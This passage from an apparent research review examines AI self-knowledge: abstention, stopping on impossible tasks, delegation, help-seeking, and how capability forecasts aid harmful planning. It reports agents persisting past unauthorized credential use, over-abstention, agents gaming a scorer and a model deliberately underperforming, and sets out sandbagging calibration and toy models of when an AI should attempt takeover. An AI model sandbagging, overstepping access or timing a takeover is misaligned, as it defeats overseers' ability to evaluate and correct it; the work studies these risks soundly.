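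The behavior also varies between models and prompts. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the researchers excluded it from the analysis. In another part of the study, they told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the original wording, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably.

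GPT-4o's abstentions weren't very useful either. The percentages below are shares of all 1,000 questions.

| | No option to abstain | Option to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 63.7% | 30.0% |
| Wrong | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Abstained | 0% | 56.6% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 63.7% | 69.1% |

GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions it would have got right, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose by about five percentage points. The probabilities it gave to its answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If it had answered the same number of questions but picked those with the highest probabilities, it should have got more than 90% of them right.

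If a right answer earns 1 point, GPT-4o's pattern of abstention beats answering every question only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points. It beats always abstaining only when a wrong answer loses less than about 2.2 points. Some of this over-deferral probably comes from the prompt, which included advice that it was better to be safe than sorry and a warning that some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one.

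### Seeing the obstacle and carrying on

On longer tasks, an agent can recognize a good reason to stop and still continue. Chen and colleagues altered computer tasks so that no agent could properly complete them. Some lacked something essential, some had conflicting requirements, and others had an obstacle that the agent would find only partway through. The altered tasks test knowledge of the task more than self-knowledge, but they also test whether an agent acts on a problem it recognizes.

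An agent built on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but stopped properly in only 26. To get credit for stopping, it had to formally abandon the task, give the correct reason and not invent a result. In some of the other 28 cases, it may therefore have failed to follow the procedure rather than tried to continue.

Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

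The researchers then used an automated search to improve the prompts and control flow around the model. When the search rewarded only proper stopping, the score on the tasks used for the search rose from 45% to 94%. In a simulated retail service, a similar search raised that score from 42% to 61%, but the improvement didn't carry over to new tasks. The agent stopped properly on 8 of 32 new impossible requests, the same as before, and completed 9 of 32 ordinary requests, down from 19.

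A search that also rewarded completed work did better. The agent still completed 19 of the 32 ordinary requests, and it stopped properly on 10 of the 32 impossible ones, up from 8. It attempted each new request only once, so that increase could easily be chance.

### Choosing between one's own answer and a helper's

The action threshold treats handing over as worth zero, but its real value depends on who takes over. Suppose a helper succeeds with probability q and costs k in fees and waiting time. The system should attempt the task itself if

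p·r − (1 − p)·c > q·r − (1 − q)·c − k

which simplifies to

p > q − k / (r + c)

Suppose a success earns 1 point (r = 1), a failure loses 5 (c = 5), and handing a task to a helper loses 0.3. If the helper succeeds 95% of the time, the system should keep any task on which its own chance of success is above 90%.

The right value of q is the helper's success rate on the tasks the system hands over, which may be unusually hard. An engineer who can fix 95% of all bugs might fix only 70% of those that an agent gives up on. Handing over such a bug would lose 1.1 on average, so it would be better to leave the bug alone unless the agent's own chance of fixing it is above 83%.

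In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested a simpler version of this choice, called the Delegate Game. A model sees how often a teammate answered earlier questions correctly. For each new question, it either answers or delegates, without having to state its confidence. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. There is no penalty for delegating, and a wrong answer only misses the point for that question, so the model should delegate whenever the teammate is more likely than it is to be right.

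Most recent models made some use of their own confidence. But after Ackerman accounted for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's length and topic, the correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly in an earlier test was never above 0.3 (1 would be a perfect match). The models' answer probabilities, where available, predicted the choice somewhat better, with a correlation of almost 0.5 at best.

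The models also relied on misleading clues. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at answering them. Nearly 30% of the visible features that significantly predicted delegation were signs that the model was likely to be right.

Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some were reluctant to delegate even to one with a perfect record. An interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little, while Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. The pattern was similar when models had no teammate and could pass instead, so misjudging the teammate's ability doesn't seem to explain it.

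If a model knows which questions to keep, the team should do better than either member alone. Of the models Ackerman tested, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 managed this on any set of questions. Its team beat the better member by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Most teams did much worse than their better member.

### Asking for help at a certain loss

Models are even worse at weighing the penalty for getting help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could answer exam questions themselves or consult an expert. A right answer from either source earned one point and a wrong answer earned nothing, but consulting the expert deducted a fee and a waiting penalty from the score. A model should therefore ask only when the expert's accuracy minus the total deductions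 is higher than its own chance of being right.

At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, even a right answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points or less. Answering alone could never score below zero, so asking was a mistake however unsure the model was. The seven models still asked between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time.

The models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they didn't properly weigh their confidence against the expert's accuracy and the cost of asking. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. In four models, introducing a small cost increased requests by at least 12 points.

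All seven models could identify the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. They were less reliable at picking out the stated probability that their own answer was right, succeeding 53.7% to 100% of the time. When You and colleagues gave them the accuracies and costs, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Supplying the expected score of each action raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. But when the researchers added a table of expected scores to real questions, all three models they tested became less accurate on the questions they answered themselves.

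Excessive requests for help take up people's time even when no one deducts points for them, and a reviewer with a long queue may check each case less carefully. Anthropic tells Claude not to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe and not to check in more often than necessary on simple tasks.

Training can reduce the problem. You et al. trained three models to make better choices, which cut the points they lost through bad decisions by 59% to 87% on new questions with similar costs. But the models also became less consistent, more often making different choices in situations where asking had the same expected score.

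The researchers also had a simple outside rule, instead of the model, choose between the model's answer and that of an expert, the larger Qwen3-32B, by comparing their expected scores. In a test of eight models on 2,000 trivia questions, the rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own choices.

But self-knowledge about individual questions contributed nothing to that gain. When You and colleagues replaced each model's confidence on a question with its average accuracy on earlier questions, the rule did as well or slightly better. One of the models, Gemma-4-E4B, had the same confidence on every question, about 52% after calibration.

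## The case that self-knowledge aids strategic planning

The estimates that let an agent hand over the repairs it would botch can also help it choose a plan that avoids whatever it does badly. That is welcome if the plan is to move a company's database and dangerous if the plan is to steal it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, make a broad version of this point in a review of what AI systems know about themselves and their surroundings. Such knowledge makes systems more capable, they argue, and also adds to the risks. For capability self-knowledge in particular, the argument runs like this:

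| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Some AI system has goals its developers did not intend, or a user with harmful goals. | Empirical for users, mostly assumed for a system's own goals |
| Its plans have steps that can fail, and failure costs the system or its user something. | Empirical, though the cost varies between plans |
| Better forecasts of its own success lead to better plans. | Mathematical if the system acts on its forecasts, and empirical as to whether it does |
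| Better plans do more harm. | Assumed |

It follows that self-knowledge increases the harm such a system can do.

Some users have harmful goals. Barkan and colleagues cite a cyber-espionage campaign that relied on an AI agent, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its failures is more useful to the attacker. There is less evidence about AI systems' own goals. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, but the break-in doesn't show that they had a lasting goal to plan for.

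In theory, accurate forecasts can't make a planner worse off on average, because it can always ignore them. But a system may not use what it knows. The GPT-5.5 agent, for example, recognized most of its impossible tasks but often failed to stop properly.

The assumption that better plans do more harm is easier to doubt, because a system that misjudges its abilities can also do damage by failing. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's investigation found that persistence on apparently impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face incident. An agent that saw those tasks were hopeless and stopped might have done less harm. The argument therefore applies best to a system or user that is determined to pursue a harmful goal and would lose something by failing.

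### Ten steps

Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. A system that gives each step a 95% chance of success expects the whole plan to work about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is 0.60. If the true figure for each step is 85%, the plan will work only about 20% of the time. Overestimating each step by 10 percentage points therefore means overestimating the whole plan by about 40 percentage points. If success earns one point and failure loses one, the system expects to gain about 0.2 points on average but will actually lose about 0.6.

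Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a plan can be. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the plan falls to s after about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. With s set to 50%, this gives the longest plan that is at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that ten steps succeed | Longest plan with at least even odds |
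|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 4 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 692 steps |

A system that confuses 99% reliability per step with 99.9% is off by less than one percentage point, but it misjudges how long a plan it can complete by a factor of ten. For plans near the limit of what a system can do, small errors in its estimate of its own reliability therefore matter more as it becomes more reliable.

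### Finding the weak step

An agent might have to move an online shop to new software in ten steps. Nine of the steps each succeed 97% of the time, but writing a payment module succeeds only 26% of the time, so the whole plan has about a 20% chance of success. An agent that knows only this total can accept or reject the plan, but one that also knows which step is likely to fail can buy a ready-made payment module and configure it instead. If buying and configuring each succeed 90% of the time, the plan's chance of success rises to about 62%, even though it is now one step longer.

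If no ready-made module exists, the agent can still save effort by changing the order of the steps. Suppose a failed step ends the project. An agent that leaves the payment module until last will attempt about nine steps on average, while one that starts with it will attempt about three. Both orders have the same chance of success, but starting with the payment module wastes much less work.

Neither change helps much if all ten steps are equally unreliable. When each succeeds 85% of the time, replacing one with a step that always works raises the plan's chance of success only from 20% to 23%. To choose a better plan, the agent must be able to tell reliable steps from unreliable ones. Knowing its average reliability only helps it decide whether to go ahead.

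The same calculation applies to a harmful plan. A system that knows which step it is most likely to get wrong could avoid that step, or the person directing it could do that step herself.

### When steps depend on each other

A system could know exactly how reliable each step of a plan is and still have little idea whether the plan would work. If ten steps each succeed 85% of the time but are not independent, the chance that all ten succeed could be anywhere from zero to 85%. It is 85% if the steps always fail together, for example because the agent either understands the software or doesn't, and zero if at least one step fails in every attempt.

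Language models' mistakes often lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, and had them keep a running total of the numbers as the words arrived one at a time. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more errors later. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned before answering. A model that judged its reliability by its first step, and worked without reasoning, would therefore have been much too optimistic about a long plan.

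Recovery has the opposite effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model of an agent working for 100 steps. At each step without an outstanding error, the agent has a 3% chance of making one. While an error is outstanding, it has a 5% chance at each step of causing irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects its errors, it has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an outstanding error at each step, that rises to about 60%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an agent can know how often it makes errors and still misjudge a plan's chance of avoiding irreversible failure by about 50 percentage points if it doesn't know how often it recovers.

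Real agents recover from errors unevenly. Wang and colleagues cite data on a coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually worked 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks produce more failed edits, which may explain part of that drop. Wang and colleagues also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of these, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover overall.

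An AI agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so retrying often can't replace knowing which tasks are feasible. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, discusses data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

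Average success rates for tasks of a given length don't solve the problem either. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's risk of failure might be constant for each minute that the task would take a person. If so, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. Later analyses, including one by Ord, suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the usual curves of success against task length can't show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. For the same reason, an agent can't use such a curve to tell whether the task it is planning is an easy one.

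### A model of costly contracts

The ten-step example shows how much forecasts could matter, but not how much real models' forecasts help. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) estimated this with a simple model of acquiring resources in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a post that preceded their paper. In the model, an agent receives a series of contract offers. It earns r if it accepts a contract and succeeds, loses c if it accepts and fails, and neither gains nor loses anything if it declines.

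Let f be the share of contracts that the agent can complete. As before, TPR is the share of those that it accepts, and FPR is the share of the others that it accepts. Then

expected profit per contract offered = f·r·TPR − (1 − f)·c·FPR

The first term is what the agent earns from accepted contracts that it can complete, and the second is what it loses on accepted contracts that it can't. If it can complete half the contracts, and a success earns as much as a failure loses (r = c = 1), the profit per offer is (TPR − FPR)/2. An agent with perfect self-knowledge earns 0.5 per offer, and one that accepts at random earns zero.

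Barkan and colleagues calculated profits from models' forecasts on the BigCodeBench Python tasks. They weighted the tasks so that every model had a 50% success rate, which removed the advantage of being more capable. They then compared two ways of using the forecasts. In the first, an agent uses its uncorrected estimates and accepts any contract whose estimated chance of success is above its action threshold, here 50%. In the second, someone who has seen the agent's past results corrects for overconfidence by choosing the cutoff that would have earned the most.

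When its confidence estimates were taken at face value, GPT-4.1 accepted every contract and made zero profit. With a corrected cutoff of 97% confidence, it earned about 0.1 per offer, a fifth of what perfect self-knowledge would earn. This means it must have accepted contracts it could complete about 20 percentage points more often than contracts it couldn't. The profit may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same results to choose the cutoff and to calculate the profit.

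The face-value figure applies to an agent acting alone on its own estimates. The corrected figure applies to a user who has kept a record of the agent's results, and could also apply to a future agent that has learned about its overconfidence from experience or from research papers in its training data.

Weak self-knowledge is of little use when most contracts are too hard. Accepting some contracts beats declining them all only if

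TPR / FPR > (1 − f)·c / (f·r)

If an agent gains as much from a success as it loses from a failure, and can complete only a tenth of the contracts, then to come out ahead it must be more than nine times as likely to accept a contract it can complete as one it can't. Barkan and colleagues found that when agents could complete only a small share of the contracts, current models did no better than chance, even with corrected cutoffs. The same was true when the share was large, because accepting everything is then hard to beat. This limits the danger from a system that could carry out only a few of the harmful plans open to it, unless it loses very little by failing.

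A stronger model showed the same combination of poor calibration and useful ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its forecasts still ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

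Suppose an agent gains five points for solving a conjecture and loses one for failing. An attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 17%, so an agent that trusted these forecasts would attempt all 87 conjectures. It would gain 45 points from its nine successes and lose 78 from its failures, for a net loss of 33. The 17 conjectures that the model rated at 75% or higher included four of the nine it solved. Attempting only those would have gained 20 points and lost 13, for a net gain of 7. Nine successes are too few to be sure that the ranking is informative. If the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, four or more of the nine successes would still fall in that group about 7% of the time.

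### Learning to decline

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment tested whether models could correct their own overconfidence as they went along. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program, learned whether the program worked, and gained or lost a dollar. The researchers kept the full history in the prompt and told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

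To keep the success rate at 50%, the researchers drew on 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can form 512 sequences. The researchers used every sequence once and filled each position with a random task of the required type. They replaced some tasks for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the task set was built. On average, a model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would earn nothing, while one with perfect self-knowledge would earn 50 cents per offer.

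GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of its offers, as a model with perfect self-knowledge would, and its profits rose. Profits also rose a lot for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. More capable models tended to learn better, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model completely lost its overconfidence. Even after repeated failures, all of them predicted they would succeed more than half the time.

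The models that learned to decline had improved very little at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and Sonnet 3.5 had not improved at all. Its profit rose because it had started to use the ranking it already had. A model that accepts every contract has a TPR and FPR of 100%, so it earns nothing however well it ranks them. Suppose it then accepts only the half it rates highest, and this half includes 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones. It earns 15 cents per offer with the same ranking, and therefore the same AUROC.

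Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, meaning that the model gave losses more weight than equal gains. They first found the confidence level, p, at which each model switched from declining to accepting. At that level, the contract should seem neither better nor worse than keeping its current winnings, w. If u(w) is the value the model's choices imply for having w dollars, then

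p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no winnings accepts only contracts it thinks have more than an 80% chance of success. If a gain of one dollar is worth 1 to it, a loss of one dollar must be worth −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. Every model the researchers tested was risk averse in this sense.

An overconfident but cautious model can therefore make much the same choices as a well-calibrated one, so overconfidence is an unreliable safeguard against harmful planning. Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, needed only a few results to compensate for much of its overconfidence, although it had clear feedback after each attempt and could lose only a dollar at a time.

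### Why sandbagging requires a forecast

Governments or developers may restrict systems that score above a certain level on a test, which gives a system or its owner a reason to want a lower score. Deliberately scoring below one's ability is called sandbagging. To fall short by a chosen amount, a system has to know what it would score if it tried.

Suppose a system would get 60% of the questions on a test right but expects to get 90%, and it aims for a score of 45%. It thinks it needs to halve its score, so it does, and ends up with 30%. An overconfident system undershoots its target because it would have failed some of the questions it expected to get right.

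Barkan and colleagues calculated how large this error would be for real models. They used each model's forecasts and results on BigCodeBench to work out what it would score if it sandbagged by aiming for GPT-4.1's score. No model sandbagged in the experiment itself. They assumed that evaluators would be suspicious of any score below that of Llama Scout, the weakest model they tested. Every model would have scored far below that threshold. Claude Opus 4 would have scored significantly worse than both Llama Scout and GPT-4o-mini.

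Hitting a target score in this simulation depends on calibration rather than discrimination. A model that knew how overconfident it was could therefore fix much of its error with one overall correction, and a person with the model's past results could supply that correction. More capable Claude models already tended to score closer to the target, but the Llama and GPT models did not show this trend.

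The undershoot also disappears for a system that can answer every question, because it can't overestimate a perfect score. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend that tests with regulatory consequences include many questions beyond the system's ability and give it little information about its own calibration.

Evaluators can recognize a suspicious score only if they know roughly what the system can do. A very low score from Opus 4 is odd because it has done better before, but a new system may have no such record. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) develops statistical tests that use only a system's behavior to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence in a simplified setting.

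Evidence that models will sandbag comes partly from experiments in which researchers gave them a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which researchers instructed a model to answer incorrectly if the right answer might reveal dangerous information. In another, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and warned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the questions right. It scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The model connected its goal to its score, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat.

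Barkan and colleagues extend their reasoning to systems that try to evade human oversight, where failed attempts can also be costly.

### From coding tasks to harmful plans

These estimates of how much self-knowledge helps come from short Python tasks, each with a clear specification and a single attempt. A model's forecasts may be better or worse for a harmful plan, which might involve deceiving people or working on unfamiliar systems. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well but did much worse on other tasks. Barkan and colleagues also turned off hidden reasoning in their contract experiments, whereas an agent making a real plan could use it.

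The second experiment also provides little evidence about privileged self-knowledge. All the original models could solve one set of tasks and none could solve the other, so a general sense of which tasks are hard was enough to choose well. A user with harmful goals could get the same help from an outside predictor, so making agents worse at judging themselves would do little to stop that user. It might still hinder a system acting alone.

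Stated confidence also may not guide a model's decisions. It is somewhat reassuring that Barkan and colleagues found models' choices closely followed the probabilities they gave. But the models wrote each probability immediately before the decision, in the same reply, which may have made the two more likely to match. Kumaran and colleagues avoided that problem by asking for confidence separately. In all four models they analyzed, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after they accounted for the probabilities it gave to the answer options. Their test used multiple-choice questions, so it is only indirect evidence about longer plans.

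A model's activations can hold information that its stated confidence leaves out, so these studies may underestimate how well it could plan. Training might also teach the model to use that information without improving its stated estimates.

The contract results come from models released by 2025, but overconfidence has persisted in newer ones. Among the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, 62% of the estimates of success for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%. A planner with errors like these would start many plans that fail and reject few that would succeed. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, models predicted the hidden scores of work they had finished. Every model's predictions were too high on average, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. This test measures confidence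 after the work is done rather than forecasting beforehand, but an agent that overrates its finished work has little reason to fix it.

Training could improve this poor discrimination. Hathidara also rewarded a small agent for accurate confidence on recorded attempts at a simulated shopping task, and the AUROC of its confidence at individual steps rose from 0.46 to 0.85. It was still 0.81 after Hathidara controlled for step number and output length. The recordings were of the untrained agent, so the result doesn't show that the trained agent would choose better plans.

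## Deciding when to act: patience, premature attempts and warning shots

A system that plans to seize power may get only one attempt, so it has to decide when to act as well as whether to act. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how such a system might cooperate while it is weak, even if its goals are bad, because people can still shut it down or retrain it. It would stop cooperating once it expected to win, a change that Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Until then, it would behave much like a system with good goals, so a record of good behavior is only weak evidence that a system's goals are good.

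To decide when to act, the system needs to estimate its own strength. This is unusually hard to do in advance because the plan would have many steps, the system could never have practiced the whole of it, and success would depend on how people and other AI systems responded. A system could know exactly how well it writes software and still misjudge how quickly someone would notice a break-in.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

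In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a system comparing its best plan for gaining power against its developers' wishes with its best peaceful option. Its choice depends on five factors:

- how satisfied it would be with the peaceful option
- how much it values the power it would gain, which he calls ambition
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying, which he calls inhibition
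- how much it dislikes trying and failing, which he calls failure aversion
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed

Let B be the value of the peaceful option, F the value of a failed attempt, and p the system's estimated chance of success. Let A be the value of success, after subtracting the system's dislike of what it had to do to get there. The attempt is better than the peaceful option if

p·A + (1 − p)·F > B

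Provided that success is better than failure, this means

p > (B − F) / (A − F)

This is the same action threshold as before, because success gains the system A − B and failure loses it B − F.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but even then she would have to live abroad under a false identity. He doesn't put numbers on the outcomes, so suppose that keeping her job is worth 40 to her, a failed theft −100, and a successful one 100, less 20 for her dislike of lying and stealing. The table shows how the chance of success she would need before attempting the theft moves when one thing changes.

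| | A | F | B | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 80 | −100 | 40 | 78% |
| No objection to lying or stealing | 100 | −100 | 40 | 70% |
| A job she likes much more | 80 | −100 | 70 | 94% |
| A milder punishment | 80 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| A job she is about to lose, with nothing to replace it | 80 | −100 | −80 | 11% |

With the starting values, a 50% chance of success isn't enough. If she valued her job more than the stolen money, no chance of success would be high enough. The last row matters for AI systems because a system that expects its developers to delete it may have little to lose. It could make an attempt that will probably fail, even if its forecast is perfectly accurate.

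Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks people can combine the two approaches with AI systems too. A better peaceful option raises the chance of success an AI system would need before acting, and better security lowers its actual chance of success.

Accurate forecasts matter most to a system whose chance of success is near its threshold for acting. Carlsmith argues that much of the classic writing on AI takeover instead assumes a superintelligent system that could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system hardly needs to consider failure, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. It will act if it values success even slightly more than the peaceful option. If it underestimated its chances by 10 percentage points, it would usually still make the same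 decision.

### What waiting costs

A system that waits for better odds may lose its chance. Its developers may replace it with a newer model, discover what it is planning or retrain it in a way that changes its goals. Another AI system with different goals may act first. These risks matter more to some systems than to others. If a system expects its replacement to have nearly the same goals, it loses little by leaving the attempt to its successor. A system whose only goal is to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes has no reason to plan years ahead.

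Let p₀ be the system's chance of success if it acts now, p₁ its chance if it acts in a year, and h the risk that it loses its opportunity during that year. Suppose it considers losing the opportunity exactly as bad as failing. Waiting is then better if

(1 − h)·p₁ > p₀

Suppose a system's chance of success starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points a year until it levels off at 90%. The best time to act then depends heavily on h.

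| Yearly risk of losing the opportunity | Best time to act | Chance of success at that time | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | after 8 years | 90% | 60% |
| 15% | after 5 years | 60% | 27% |
| 30% | after 2 years | 30% | 15% |
| 60% | immediately | 10% | 10% |

If a system waits to act, its overall chance of success is lower than its chance at the time of acting, because it may not last that long. A system under pressure should therefore act early, at poor odds, even if it forecasts perfectly.

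Now suppose the yearly risk is 15% and the system misjudges its chance of success. One version always overestimates it by 30 percentage points, and another underestimates it by 30 points, or puts it at zero when the true chance is below 30%.

| Estimate | Acts after | True chance of success then | Overall chance of success | Overall chance of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points too high | 2 years | 30% | 22% | 51% |
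| Accurate | 5 years | 60% | 27% | 18% |
| 30 points too low | 8 years | 90% | 25% | 3% |

Overconfidence and underconfidence both make the system slightly less likely to succeed, but they differ in how often they lead to failed attempts that could alert people. The overconfident system is almost three times as likely as the accurate one to make a failed attempt, while the underconfident system rarely makes one.

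The numbers are invented. Some errors in a system's estimates would not change when it acts. For example, if it doubled all its estimates, it would still act at the right moment, because the rule depends only on the ratio between this year's chance and next year's.

### The most overconfident system acts first

A warning shot is a harmful attempt by an AI that fails or does limited damage, but is visible enough to alert people to the danger. If many systems were waiting to act, the first attempt would probably come from one that badly overestimated its chances. Its failure could expose the danger before systems with better judgment of their chances were ready to act. Some writers on AI risk therefore expect overconfidence to protect people.

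A toy model from online discussions of AI risk shows how strong this effect could be. In it, 1,000 systems are all secretly planning to take over. Each guesses how many years of preparation it needs for, say, an 80% chance of winning, and acts when that time is up. The right answer is ten years. The guesses average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so about two thirds of them fall between eight and twelve.

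Only the lowest guess determines when the first attempt happens. A single system has about a 0.1% chance of guessing less than four years, but among 1,000 independent systems there is about a 74% chance that at least one will. On average, the lowest of 1,000 such guesses is 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected time of the first attempt is

10 − 2 × 3.24 ≈ 3.5 years

The lowest guess is on average about 8.3 years with three systems and about 6.9 with ten. Each guess is equally likely to be above or below ten years, so the chance that none is too low is one in eight with three systems and about one in a thousand with ten.

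Real systems would not all appear at once, so one version of the model has developers release them over five years. Over those five years, the preparation time needed falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the guesses falls from three years to one. Half of the first attempts come within 1.7 years, and the typical first attempt is more than seven years premature.

An accurate later system can also act before an overoptimistic early one. Suppose the first systems need about 100 years of preparation, and systems released 50 years later need only one year. Even an early system that guesses 60 years will still be preparing when an accurate later one acts in year 51. The protection therefore depends on how quickly AI improves, as well as on how much the systems' guesses vary.

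### When systems make the same mistakes

The toy model assumes that the systems make independent errors. This is unlikely, because models tend to agree about which tasks are hard, including when they are wrong. An original calculation, which is not part of the published toy model, shows how much this could matter. Let ρ be the correlation between any two systems' guesses. Each guess is then

10 + 2·(√ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ)·Eᵢ)

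where Z is an error that all the systems share and Eᵢ is system i's own error. Both are random draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The shared error doesn't change the gaps between guesses, so it can't push the lowest guess further below the others. The expected time of the first attempt is therefore

10 − 2·√(1 − ρ)·m

where m is how far the lowest independent guess would be below the mean, in standard deviations.

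| Number of systems | m | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.3 years | 8.8 years | 9.5 years |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 years | 7.8 years | 9.0 years |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 years | 5.4 years | 8.0 years |

A thousand systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 give little more warning than three with independent errors. About one time in seven, all thousand guess at least ten years, so none acts too early. If their errors were independent, this would almost never happen.

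The correlation could be very high if many of the systems are copies of one model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 were copies of a single internal research model at OpenAI. Copies can still reach different conclusions, because they see different things and their outputs are partly random, but they could make far fewer independent forecasts than there are agents.

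A shared error could also make systems act either too early or too late. Current coding agents are overconfident about whether they will succeed, which would make them act too early. But recent models have overestimated how long tasks would take them, and a system that overestimated its preparation time would wait too long. Neither result comes from anything like a takeover, so it would be risky to count on future systems to act too early.

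A premature attempt may also succeed. In the toy model, ten years of preparation gives a system an 80% chance of winning, so one that acts after eight years might still have a good chance. A very cautious system that waits until it thinks it is 99.999% likely to win could overestimate its chances considerably and still probably win.

### Why a failed attempt may not protect people

Developers may remove the most overconfident systems before those systems make a failed attempt that could serve as a warning. An agent that keeps losing money on trades or submitting broken software will probably not stay in use for long. But no system gets repeated practice at defeating everyone who would oppose it, so removing overconfident systems should improve forecasts of success at frequent tasks much more than forecasts of success at a single large attempt.

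A system could also learn about its chances of success by testing one step of a plan at a time. This is easier with copies of a model, because one copy can take a risk and the rest can learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues saw similar behavior among the agents that broke into Hugging Face, some of which risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that informed the others. These agents were trying to trick the test's automated scorer, but copies that cooperated in this way could also use small experiments to improve their forecasts for a larger plan.

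A failed takeover attempt can still do serious harm, for example if the system releases a dangerous virus. Less serious failures can be misleading, because people who see a clumsy attempt may conclude that AI systems are too incompetent to be dangerous. This mistake would be harder to make if increasingly capable attempts followed.

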